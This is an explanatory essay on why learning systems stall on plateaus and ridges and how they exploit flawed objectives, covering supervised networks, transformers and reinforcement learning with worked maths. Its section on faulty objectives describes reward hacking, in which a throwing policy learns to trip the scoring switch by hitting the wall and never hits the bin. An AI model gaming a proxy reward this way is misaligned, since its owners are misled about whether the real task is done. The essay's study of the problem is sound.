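# Plateaus, narrow ridges and exploited objectives in learning systems

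## Objectives, landscapes and three ways optimisation goes wrong

Optimisation, in machine learning, means repeatedly adjusting a system's numerical settings to raise a score, or to lower it if the score counts errors. Most learning systems now in use work this way. Engineers choose a score, and a training procedure changes the settings a little at a time in whatever direction improves it. Three problems recur. A plateau is a region where the score hardly changes whichever way the settings move, so training has no direction to follow. A ridge is a thin path with steep sides, where the score improves only along the path. An exploit is behaviour that improves the score but is not the task the score was supposed to measure.

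### The objective and its landscape

A machine throws a ball at a bin ten metres away. Its two adjustable settings, the angle and speed of the throw, are its parameters. Someone has to choose an objective, a number that measures how good each throw is. One possible choice is the negative of the squared distance, in metres, between the bin and the spot where the ball lands, so that higher is better. An objective that counts errors, and that training lowers, is usually called a loss. Everything below also applies to a loss, with up and down exchanged. The objective has a value for every combination of angle and speed, and plotting each value as a height above its combination gives a surface with hills and hollows, called the landscape.

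At 60 degrees and 9 metres per second the ball lands 2.85 metres short (ignoring air resistance), for a score of −8.12. Raising the speed by 0.1 metres per second brings the score to −7.23. Lowering the angle by one degree instead brings it to −7.34. The slopes are therefore about +9 per metre per second and −0.8 per degree. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Gradient ascent moves all the parameters a short way in that direction, measures the slopes again and repeats. Andrew Barto, in *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space*, writes the step as x + η∇f(x), where x is the current setting, ∇f(x) is the gradient of the objective f, and η is the learning rate, which scales the length of the step. In a neural network the parameters are the connection weights. A large language model has billions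 of them, so gradient ascent takes the same kind of step in a landscape with billions of dimensions.

The method uses only local information. *The Mountain in the Machine* (Kellogg, 2021) quotes a textbook passage that compares it to looking for the top of Mount Everest in a thick fog.

### Policies and the policy-gradient update

Gradient ascent needs the slopes, but often there is no formula for calculating them. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky's early survey of the field, describes this problem as a black box with several inputs and one output, E. The experimenter wants to maximise E but has no mathematical description of it. The experimenter can test each input separately. Minsky also describes a scheme that handles all the inputs at once. Each input varies randomly around a mean value, and the device correlates these variations with the changes in E, then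 slowly shifts each mean in the direction correlated with increases in E.

Policy-gradient training, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), works on much the same principle. Suppose the machine's angle is fixed at 45 degrees and it draws the speed v of each throw at random from a bell curve with mean m and a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres per second. A rule like this, which gives every action a probability, is called a policy, and m is its only parameter. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, which here is a single throw and for a language model is a whole answer or a whole session of work. The bin is 60 centimetres wide, and the reward r is 1 if the ball lands in it and 0 if it misses. The objective J(m) is the average reward over all the throws the policy might make, which here is the probability of a hit.

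After each throw the update is

m ← m + η (r − b) (v − m) / σ²

where b is a baseline, usually the recent average reward. Say that m is 9.0, which gives a hit rate of about 5 per cent, so that b is 0.05, and let η be 0.05. A throw at 9.8 metres per second lands in the bin. The update is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.8 / 0.25, or about 0.15, and the mean rises to 9.15, where the hit rate is close to 8 per cent. A miss at 8.6 also raises the mean, though only by 0.004, because a slow throw did slightly worse than the baseline.

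For any policy π with parameters θ, the rule is θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(a), where a is the sampled action and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that makes a more probable. J is the sum over actions of π(a) r(a), so its gradient is the sum of r(a) ∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇ log π(a), this gradient is the average of r(a) ∇ log π(a) over actions drawn from the policy, and sampled rollouts estimate it without bias. Subtracting a fixed baseline b from r leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one and so their gradients sum to zero. A well-chosen baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

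This kind of learner cannot inspect an alternative without trying it. Barto gives a biological parallel, the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles and tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is increasing. It can detect whether a move was good only after making it, but on average it still drifts towards higher concentrations.

### Local peaks and the mesa phenomenon

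The best-known trouble with hill-climbing is the local peak, a point higher than everything near it but lower than the best point elsewhere. A climber that accepts only improvements will stop there. On some problems this happens most of the time. One example is the eight-queens puzzle, where the goal is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Steepest-ascent climbing gets stuck on it 86 per cent of the time, according to Alex's Notes, a reader's notes on the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

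Minsky accepted that false peaks could cause trouble, and that a search caught on one would need larger steps to escape, but he doubted that they were the main obstacle. He argued that for really difficult problems, the harder part is usually "finding any significant peak at all". The objectives known for such problems often showed what he called the mesa phenomenon, named after flat-topped hills, in which a small change in a parameter makes either no difference to performance or a large one. Most of the space is then flat, and a search that takes small steps wanders without gathering information. Steps long enough to reach the next edge would be so long that the search would hardly be hill-climbing.

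The throwing machine's landscape becomes a mesa when its score changes from distance to hit or miss. At 45 degrees, only speeds between about 9.76 and 10.05 metres per second put the ball in the bin, so at 6 metres per second, a change of one metre per second in either direction leaves the score at 0. A random policy turns the cliff into a slope, but only close to the cliff. With its mean at 6.0, the policy hits less than once in ten trillion throws, so in practice every reward, the baseline and every update are 0. The gradient there is not exactly zero, but no practical number of throws would detect it, so training stalls as if it were. Training also stalls in much milder cases. With a hit rate of one in a thousand and updates computed from batches of a hundred throws, nine batches in ten contain no hit.

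Minsky based this judgement on experience and did not measure how much of any landscape is flat. Barto came to the same view, calling the lack of a hill to climb "probably more serious" than local peaks. He gives the example of searching random lists of cooking instructions, scored by taste. Hill-climbing could improve a decent recipe, but almost no random list produces anything edible to start from. Later work on neural networks has also weakened the case that local peaks are the main problem. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, start from the observation that gradient methods reach roughly the same performance from many random starting points, although the losses of deep networks are far from being single smooth bowls. If bad local optima trapped many runs, the results would probably vary more, though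 all the runs could still be stopping short of the best value by a similar amount.

Minsky also saw that flatness depends on what counts as a small step. Hill-climbing needs a structure that links trial solutions likely to be of similar merit, which he called a heuristic connection. He allowed that the method might still work on a mesa landscape with a different heuristic connection. Whether a search is on a plateau therefore depends partly on how someone has set up the problem.

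A plateau is a region where the objective barely changes over steps of the size the training procedure takes, although its value is far below the best attainable. The course notes *Local Search* distinguish a shoulder, a plateau with an uphill edge that a long enough random walk can find, from a flat, where every way out first goes downhill. Researchers also use the word for a period of time. Yoshida and Okada (2019) use "plateau phenomenon" to mean that the loss stops decreasing during learning. The two kinds of plateau usually occur together, but a run can also stall for other reasons.

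The gradient is zero at a local maximum, but it is also zero in the middle of a flat plain and at a saddle point, from which the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. Barto is therefore imprecise when he writes that a point where the gradient is zero is a local maximum.

### Ridges

Suppose the score is again the negative squared distance, but with 0.1 points subtracted for every metre per second of speed, to spare the motor. At 60 degrees and 10.64 metres per second, the ball lands in the middle of the bin and the score is −1.06. A gentler throw at a flatter angle would score higher. But lowering only the angle, to 55 degrees, makes the ball overshoot, and the score falls to −1.78. Lowering only the speed, to 10.22 metres per second, makes the ball drop short, and the score falls to −1.63. Making both changes together raises the score to −1.02. Good throws lie along a thin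 curved line in the plane of angle and speed. The score rises slowly along that line and falls quickly on either side.

Textbooks describe the same shape for searches that move between separate states. The notes *search in complex environments* (2023) reproduce Russell and Norvig's picture of a grid of states laid over a rising ridge. The grid cuts the ridge into a series of local maxima that aren't directly connected, so a greedy climber stops at any one it reaches. *Computational Intelligence*, by Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, describes it as a foothill where looking several steps ahead might help. This fits the throwing machine, because two moves in succession succeed where either alone fails.

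*How to discover the right direction* (Deniz Yuret, 1997) gives the most useful definition of a ridge for continuous settings, as a region where only a small fraction of the possible directions lead to a better value. Yuret explains that shorter steps help because a small enough neighbourhood on a smooth landscape looks like a tilted plane, so the chance that a random step goes uphill approaches one half as the step shrinks. But shorter steps also make progress slower. Cutting the machine's speed by 0.01 metres per second raises the score by less than a thousandth of a point, while the joint move gains about four hundredths. Testing every combination of moves doesn't help much either, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. In *The ridge problem*, Yuret counts 3ⁿ − 1 directions when each of n parameters may go up, go down or stay the same: 8 for two parameters, 26 for three,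 and 59,048 for ten.

Gradient ascent can move in any direction and so avoids that count, but steep sides still limit the length of its steps.

### When the objective is at fault

Nothing so far has questioned whether a high score means a good throw. In practice somebody has to measure the throws. Let a switch on the bin do it, one that registers a hit when it feels a jolt, and let any ball thrown faster than 14 metres per second strike the wall behind the bin hard enough to trip the switch. There are now two quantities. The true reward is whether the ball went into the bin, which is what the owner wants. The proxy reward is the reading of the switch, and training uses only that. An exploit is a behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task, such as throwing at the wall. (Researchers use several competing definitions of the broader term reward hacking.)

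If the policy's mean starts at 13 metres per second, about one throw in forty trips the switch. Each time, the update raises the mean, as it did after the genuine hit at 9.8. Once the mean has passed 16, almost every throw trips the switch. A policy with the same spread that aims for the bin gets at most 23 per cent of its balls in, with a mean of about 9.9. The training procedure has therefore worked correctly and found the highest part of its landscape.

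Proxies are common because the true reward is often slow, costly or impossible to obtain during training. Minsky made a related point about how a machine should classify problems. The ideal classification might depend on a distant outcome, but a method that has to wait for that outcome can't help decide what to do now, so machines use practical approximations instead, "usually with some risk of error".

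On a plateau or a ridge, the optimiser fails to raise its objective, whereas in an exploit it successfully raises an objective that is wrong. A perfect optimiser that always found the highest point at once would not get stuck on plateaus or ridges, but it would still exploit a wrong objective, for example by throwing every ball at the wall if that scored highest.

This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a plateau also depends on the choice of objective. The machine stuck at 6 metres per second under the hit-or-miss score has a clear slope to climb under the distance score. But the hit-or-miss score, measured accurately, still ranks the best throws highest, although it gives no guidance on how to reach them. The switch gives a throw at the wall the same score as a ball in the bin, so better guidance would only bring the machine to the wall sooner.

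### What a learning curve can and cannot show

The usual record of training is the learning curve, a plot of the objective against the number of updates. If the throwing machine's curve is level, the policy may be on a plateau, with no slope that its samples can detect. It may be on a ridge, where the slopes across the path are steep and the gain along it is too small to show. It may be on a local peak. Or it may already have the best attainable score, as when a policy with its mean at 9.9 stays at 23 per cent because its fixed spread allows nothing better. To separate these cases, the owner needs other measurements, such as the size of the gradient, the effect of small deliberate changes to the settings, or an estimate of the best attainable score.

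A rising line is ambiguous in a different way, because the switch's readings climb whether the machine is learning to hit the bin or the wall. A sudden rise after a long level stretch could mark the discovery of either. More data on the proxy, gradients or curvature would not show which, because they all describe the objective, not whether it measures the task. To find out, the owner has to watch some of the throws.

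## Plateaus in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a network trains on examples with the right answers, and the loss measures how far its outputs are from those answers. Every example gives a graded error, as each throw did when the throwing machine was scored by distance, so a missing reward signal can't explain a stall. Yet the loss often drops a little, stays nearly level for a long time and then falls steeply, even though the data and training procedure haven't changed.

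### Two weights in a row

The smallest network that behaves like this has two weights. It multiplies its input x by a and the result by b, so its output is abx, and the right answer is always sx for some fixed number s. If the inputs have an average square of 1, half the mean squared error is

E = (s − ab)² / 2

The slope of E with respect to a is −b(s − ab), which is the remaining error times the other weight, with a minus sign. Gradient descent therefore moves a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. If both weights are small, both move slowly, even when the error is large.

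Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case exactly. In the limit of very short steps, known as gradient flow, da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab), where one unit of time corresponds to 1/η updates at learning rate η. Write u for the product ab, and let the two weights start equal, in which case they stay equal. The product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), and since a² and b² both equal u,

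du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, and it levels off as it approaches s. Integrating from the starting value u₀ to s/2 gives the time the network needs to reach half its target:

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

With u₀ = 0.001, this time is about 3.5 for s = 1 and 23 for s = 0.1, or roughly 345 and 2,300 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.

Exponential growth from a tiny value hardly shows on a loss curve. For s = 1, u grows tenfold in the first 1.2 units of time, from 0.001 to 0.01, but the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.490. At time 2.4, u has reached 0.1 and the loss is still 0.405. In the next 2.2 units, u grows to 0.9 and the loss drops to 0.005.

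A network with a single weight w and output wx can compute the same functions. Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway to its target in about 0.7 units of time whether s is 1 or 0.1, with no plateau. The stall in the two-weight network thus comes from the arrangement of its weights. The point where a and b are both zero is a saddle. Moving both weights in the same direction lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite directions raises it. Training that starts near this point can reduce the loss, but the slope is very slight at first.

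Saxe and colleagues extended the result to larger linear networks, whose units only multiply and add. With uncorrelated inputs and suitably aligned starting weights, learning splits into separate copies of the two-weight problem. Each copy describes the learning of one mode, which is an input pattern associated with an output pattern, and s is the strength of the association. The network learns strong modes first. If it has two modes with strengths 1 and 0.1, its loss falls from about 0.50 to 0.005 within six units of time, but it takes another seventeen units to half learn the weaker mode. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, and so did a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

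### Hidden units that stay alike

Earlier researchers had traced plateaus to another feature of networks, the interchangeability of their hidden units (the units between input and output). In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla analysed a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of similar design. In their main example, both networks have three hidden units, and each student unit should end up matching a different teacher unit. The student's error stops falling when each of its units resembles all three teacher units equally, which happens early in training.

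If the student units were interchangeable, they would all receive the same updates and gradient descent could never separate them. Random starting weights make them slightly different. Saad and Solla started the student's overlaps with the teacher at random values below 10⁻¹², and the differences between them grew, much as u does in the two-weight network, until each unit began to specialise. For small learning rates, their analysis gives an error of 0.0203 on the plateau and a plateau length inversely proportional to the learning rate. Raising the rate shortens the plateau, but above a certain limit the student can no longer reach the perfect solution.

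Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that duplicating a hidden unit can create a line of points with zero gradient. For example, in a network with two hidden units at its lowest possible loss, we can replace one unit with two copies that keep its incoming weights and split its outgoing weight v into λv and (1 − λ)v. Varying λ traces a line in weight space along which the enlarged network computes the same function and the gradient stays zero. Depending on the data, either every point on the line is a saddle, or one part of the line consists of local minima and the rest of saddles.

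In the mixed case, training draws the weights towards the minima. If it uses one example at a time, the weights then drift at random along the line until they reach the saddles and escape. Fukumizu and Amari simulated this with three hidden units, and the error stayed almost level for about 50,000 passes through the data before it dropped. They had deliberately placed the network next to such a line, so the simulation shows that the mechanism works but not how often it occurs in ordinary training. Yoshida and Okada later found that the length and visibility of these plateaus can depend strongly on correlations among the inputs.

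### From saddle to saddle

By 2014 the argument had moved to networks in general. A point with zero gradient is a local minimum only if the loss curves up in every independent direction. If each direction had an independent 50% chance of curving up, twenty directions would all curve up about once in a million times. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) relied on a more careful version of this argument from statistical physics. That version applies to random functions of many variables and implies that almost all zero-gradient points with a loss far above the minimum are saddles.

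Network losses are not random functions, so experiments tested the prediction on a small network trained on shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. As predicted, zero-gradient points with a higher loss had a larger share of downward directions. They also had many directions with almost no curvature. Near a saddle, the size of a gradient step in each direction is proportional to the curvature there, so gradient descent moves in the right direction, but slowly where the curvature is small. However, training does not necessarily pass close to saddles, even though they are common.

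Very small starting weights bring training close to a saddle, because a network whose weights are all zero usually sits at one. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that training from such a start visits a series of saddles, with the network capturing more independent patterns at each one. They proved a theorem for the stretch between the first two saddles. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) established the full sequence for a simplified kind of network, in which the loss curve becomes a staircase as the starting weights shrink. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof covering all of training as an open problem for deeper nonlinear networks.

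The first step of the staircase is now better understood. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how the length of the first plateau depends on the starting weights. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. Let Γ be the strength of the linear correlation between the inputs and the right answers. Up to constant factors, the time to leave the saddle is

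- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- 1/(ε^(r−2) Γ) for r of 3 or more.

With ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying 1/Γ is about 4.6 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. For r = 2, the factor depends only logarithmically on starting size, as in the two-weight formula. Adding layers of ordinary size changes only the constants.

Rawal and DeWeese also found an exception to staged learning. In a network with a single output, the target's features leave the first saddle together, in fixed proportions. Their law requires Γ to be greater than zero, so it doesn't cover tasks that have no linear correlation to start learning.

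### What a transformer does on a plateau

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also plateau when learning simple arithmetic. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied the internals of small transformers during the plateau. In their main task, the network reads sixteen numbers between 1 and 16 and must output sixteen numbers. The first output is a copy of the first input, and each later output is the sum of the input at that position and the one before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). For example, if the input begins 5, 9, 14, the correct output begins 5, 14, 6.

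The network had one layer and one attention head, the component that combines information from different positions in the sequence. Every training step used 256 newly generated sequences, so the network had no fixed set of examples to memorise. The loss barely decreased between about steps 50 and 150, then fell abruptly, and the network solved the task.

By the time it stalled, the network had learned to get the first output right, which only requires copying, but it failed on the sums. It tended to repeat the same number instead. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs identical to the next one had risen to about 0.8, compared with about 0.06 in correct answers. The network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position, had also become nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, reached about 0.95, excluding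 the correctly copied first position. Training had produced both patterns, since neither was present in the untrained network.

Each sum depends on two particular inputs, and Gopalani and Hu measured the share of the network's attention that went to the inputs each output needs. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, more gradually than the loss fell, and a noticeable part of the rise came during the plateau. Repetition and similarity were also already declining by then.

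To test whether attention was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu rescaled the attention on the correct inputs. Multiplying it by 10 from the first step made the network converge faster and kept the peak similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition. This result alone would be weak evidence, since supplying any part of the solution might help. So they also took components from a fully trained network, froze them and retrained the rest from scratch. With the trained attention (and the embeddings that feed it), the remaining layers learned quickly and without a plateau. With only the trained embeddings, or only the trained feed-forward layers that process each position separately, the plateau came back. Slow learning of attention therefore seems to cause much of the delay on this task, though they could not say why attention is slow to learn.

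Related behaviour appeared on other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the network learned the leading carry digit first. When permuting a sequence, it first produced the right items in the wrong order. On a task where correct answers never repeat a number twice in a row, the stalled network still used only a few different numbers. When the correct answer was one number repeated sixteen times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, which suggests that repetitive outputs are easy for a transformer to learn. Learning was also abrupt with deeper networks, a different optimiser and the standard softmax form of attention, though the plateau was longer with softmax.

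Gopalani and Hu then examined Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of open language models whose developers published copies saved early in training. They gave 100 school-science questions to each of four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had the models generate eight tokens (word fragments or symbols) per question. Hidden-state similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Large models therefore pass through a similar early state. These checks did not cover attention, so they don't show whether slow attention delays large models too.

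### Steady progress under a flat loss

If attention improves throughout a plateau, perhaps the network never stalls and only the plotted curve is flat. Parity tasks are another example. In these tasks, the network must determine whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. With two or more such bits, no single bit is correlated with the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarises a 2022 result by Barak and colleagues, who trained standard networks on these tasks. The networks learned them in a sharp transition after a long wait. A "Fourier gap", a small difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits, had been building up gradually, but the loss curve did not show it.

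Both examples show that a network can be changing while its loss stays level. (Steps that bounce across a narrow valley can also keep the loss level.) Measuring this change does not speed up training, because the training procedure still follows the slope of the loss. In the two-weight network, the logarithm of u would rise in almost a straight line from the start, but plotting it would not reduce the number of updates the network needs. A progress measure also usually requires knowledge of the solution. Gopalani and Hu could track attention because they knew which inputs each sum needed, but an engineer training a network on a less transparent task does not have that information.

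A sharper version of the objection is that the plateau comes from the metric. This argument began in a debate about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right, and errors are independent. A model that gets half its tokens right then succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per token it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on tokens therefore looks like a sudden new ability on whole answers. Quanta Magazine reported that the jump on addition problems became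 a gradual rise when the metric gave partial credit for answers with some correct digits. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in image networks by their choice of metric.

Critics answered that a smooth metric can measure the wrong thing. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, considered the Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities on which lower is better. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each equally often correct, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives every option a probability of a quarter scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues concluded, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities appear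 once a model's training loss falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise cites tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks, on which performance still jumps under other metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that all-or-nothing scores can hide gradual improvement, and anyone who sees a flat accuracy curve should check a more gradual measure first. But their argument does not account for the plateaus in this section. It mostly concerns comparisons between separately trained models of different sizes, whereas a plateau occurs within one training run. More importantly, the plateau that Gopalani and Hu studied appears in the cross-entropy loss, which is the kind of smooth measure Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, since it depends on the probability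 the network gives to each correct token.

### Grokking

Sudden improvement after a long flat stretch also occurs in grokking, a term that Power and colleagues introduced in 2022 for delayed generalisation. A network trains repeatedly on a small, fixed set of examples, often from arithmetic, and soon fits them almost perfectly, but it still does badly on examples kept out of training. Much later, its accuracy on those examples rises sharply. Some later writers use the term more loosely, for any abrupt improvement late in training.

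In grokking, the training loss is already low during the flat stretch, and only performance on unseen examples is stuck. This is not a plateau by the definition used here, because the objective is close to its best value. In Gopalani and Hu's runs, every batch was new, so the training loss and the loss on unseen examples were practically the same and stalled together. Plotting both losses is therefore enough to tell the two cases apart, provided some examples were kept out of training.

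## Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Supervised training supplies the right answers however badly the network is doing. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own examples by attempting the task, so a policy that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. This is why the throwing machine stalled at 6 metres per second. A policy that succeeds occasionally can also spend most of its training on a plateau.

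### One adjustable number

Consider a policy with a single parameter, z, that chooses between a right and a wrong answer. It gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so the average reward is also p.

Supervised training raises ln p, the log probability of the right answer, and the slope of ln p with respect to that answer's logit z is 1 − p. Policy-gradient training raises p itself, which has a slope of p(1 − p). At p = 0.001, the slopes are 0.999 and about 0.001. The extra factor of p appears because the policy earns a reward only when it chooses the right answer.

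With very short steps, and with one unit of time again standing for 1/η updates, the probability changes at these rates:

- supervised training: dp/dt = p(1 − p)²
- policy gradient: dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Starting from p = 0.001, supervised training reaches p = 0.5 after 7.9 units of time and the policy gradient after 1,013. From p = 0.0001, the times are 10.2 and 10,017. Making the starting probability ten times smaller adds only 2.3 units to the supervised time but multiplies the policy gradient's time by about ten. In the two-weight network, u grew exponentially from its small starting value, whereas under the policy gradient the relative growth rate of p is lower when p is smaller. The calculation uses exact gradients, as if the policy made infinitely many attempts before each update, so sampling noise does not contribute to the delay.

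### The spread of rewards

A language model can give a huge number of answers, and their rewards need not be 0 or 1. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result for this case. Let V be the model's average reward on one input, and let STD be the standard deviation of that reward, which measures how widely the rewards of different sampled answers spread around V. For rewards between −1 and 1, the length of the gradient satisfies

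‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ STD^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's raw output scores can respond to a change in its parameters. V itself does not appear on the right-hand side. If all the likely answers to a question earn about 0.2 out of a possible 1, the gradient on that question is close to zero, although the model could do much better.

The policy-gradient formula shows why. With V as the baseline, the gradient is the average of (r − V) ∇ log π over sampled answers. If almost every sampled answer earns about V, then r − V is almost always near zero. A rare excellent answer has a large r − V, but its low probability gives it little weight in the average. The factor ∇ log π cannot compensate, because the softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities, keeps the length of ∇ log π below about 1.4 Lγ. This argument also gives a tighter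 bound, proportional to STD itself.

Both bounds are only upper limits on the gradient. In the one-parameter policy at p = 0.001, STD is 0.032 and STD^(2/3) is 0.1. With L and γ both equal to 1, the theorem allows a gradient of up to 0.6, but the actual gradient is 0.001.

Razin and colleagues also proved a version of this result for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each round of updates can move the policy. Optimisers that rescale the gradient don't solve the problem either, because they rescale the combined gradient of a whole batch. Inputs whose rewards vary little still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

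Razin and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 and T5-base, older models with well under a billion parameters, using the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark. Three of the datasets contained a noticeable number of inputs for which rewards were low on average and barely varied between outputs: NarrativeQA (answering questions about a text), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words). On these inputs, the pretrained model often continued the text instead of doing the task, and its continuations all earned similarly low rewards.

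On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10 on its own and 0.54 after supervised training. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all failed to improve on 0.10. On some datasets, supervised training on only 1 per cent of the inputs let later reinforcement learning reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. The supervised examples probably helped by moving the model to a region where some of its answers scored better than others.

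These results alone could also mean that the model had sampled too few answers to find the good ones. To test this, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels per example, then changed the task so that, for some examples, none of those labels was right. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning made very little progress on these examples, while supervised training soon produced the right labels. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the learning time grows at least in proportion to 1/STD² with reinforcement learning and at most in proportion to ln(1/STD) with supervised training. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small p, STD² is about p, so the contrast is the same as in the one-parameter policy.

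### Groups in which every attempt fails

Real training has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of attempts, which makes matters worse. Many language models now train on mathematics and code with rewards from a program that checks only the final answer. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model makes G attempts, and attempt i receives the advantage

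A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage replaces r − b in the policy-gradient update. The group mean is the baseline, so the method needs no separate estimate of how well the model usually does.

If all G attempts earn the same reward, the formula gives zero divided by zero. In practice, software sets the advantages to zero (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, *Know What You Know*, 2026). The group then affects the model only through any other terms in the objective.

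The chance of getting a useful group follows directly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The attempts therefore disagree with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*. For small p this is roughly Gp. With p = 0.001 and G = 16, it is about 1.6 per cent, so the model needs around 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, for each group that teaches it anything. To have an even chance of a mixed group at this success rate, G would have to be about 693.

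At p = 0.999 the chance is also 1.6 per cent, but the lack of a signal does no harm there because the reward is already near its maximum.

Dividing by the standard deviation helps when a group contains both successes and failures. With one success in sixteen attempts, the division raises the successful attempt's advantage from 0.94 to 3.9, which makes the update about four times larger. But such groups remain just as rare, so the average update still shrinks in proportion to p. The calculation is the same if the one rewarded attempt is an exploit.

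A group of answers can also provide no learning signal even when not all of them fail, for example if a learned reward model gives every answer the same score. Partial credit, hints and easier versions of a task can restore differences in score within a group.

### Two tasks that share a parameter

So far each prompt has been on its own. When a policy learns several things at once, success on one can push it onto a plateau on another. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked this out for a problem small enough to solve exactly. (The name comes from a diagram of the learning paths, which looks a little like a ray fish.)

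The policy sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in context 2, and the other combinations earn nothing. The policy has a parameter for each context, θ₁ and θ₂, and a shared parameter θ₃, which is a general preference for action 1. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the chances of success in the two contexts are

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

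Raising θ₃ helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2. Write g₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). In the order θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, the gradient of J₁ is g₁ times (1, 0, 1) and that of J₂ is g₂ times (0, 1, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is −1/2 everywhere, so the two contexts always pull partly against each other. If training follows the gradient of J₁ + J₂ in very short steps, then

dJ₁/dt = 2g₁² − g₁g₂

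dJ₂/dt = 2g₂² − g₁g₂

Context 1 gains 2g₁² from its own gradient and loses g₁g₂ to context 2 through the shared parameter.

Both speeds are zero at the four corners, where each of J₁ and J₂ is 0 or 1. The corner (1, 1) is the optimum, and training moves away from (0, 0). The other two corners are saddle points. Near (0, 1), for instance, the policy approaches along the edge J₁ = 0 as it perfects context 2, then leaves along the edge J₂ = 1 as it learns context 1. Along the edge J₂ = 1, J₁ grows at about 2J₁², so a policy that arrives with a very small J₁ stays near the corner for a very long time.

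Interference drives policies there. J₁ falls whenever g₁ is less than half of g₂, and J₂ falls whenever g₂ is less than half of g₁. Schaul and colleagues call the regions where either happens winner-take-all regions. Near (0, 0), g₁ and g₂ are almost equal to J₁ and J₂, so a policy is in such a region if one success rate is less than half the other. If all directions from (0, 0) are equally likely, a fraction (4/π) arctan(1/2) of policies, or about 59 per cent, start in one.

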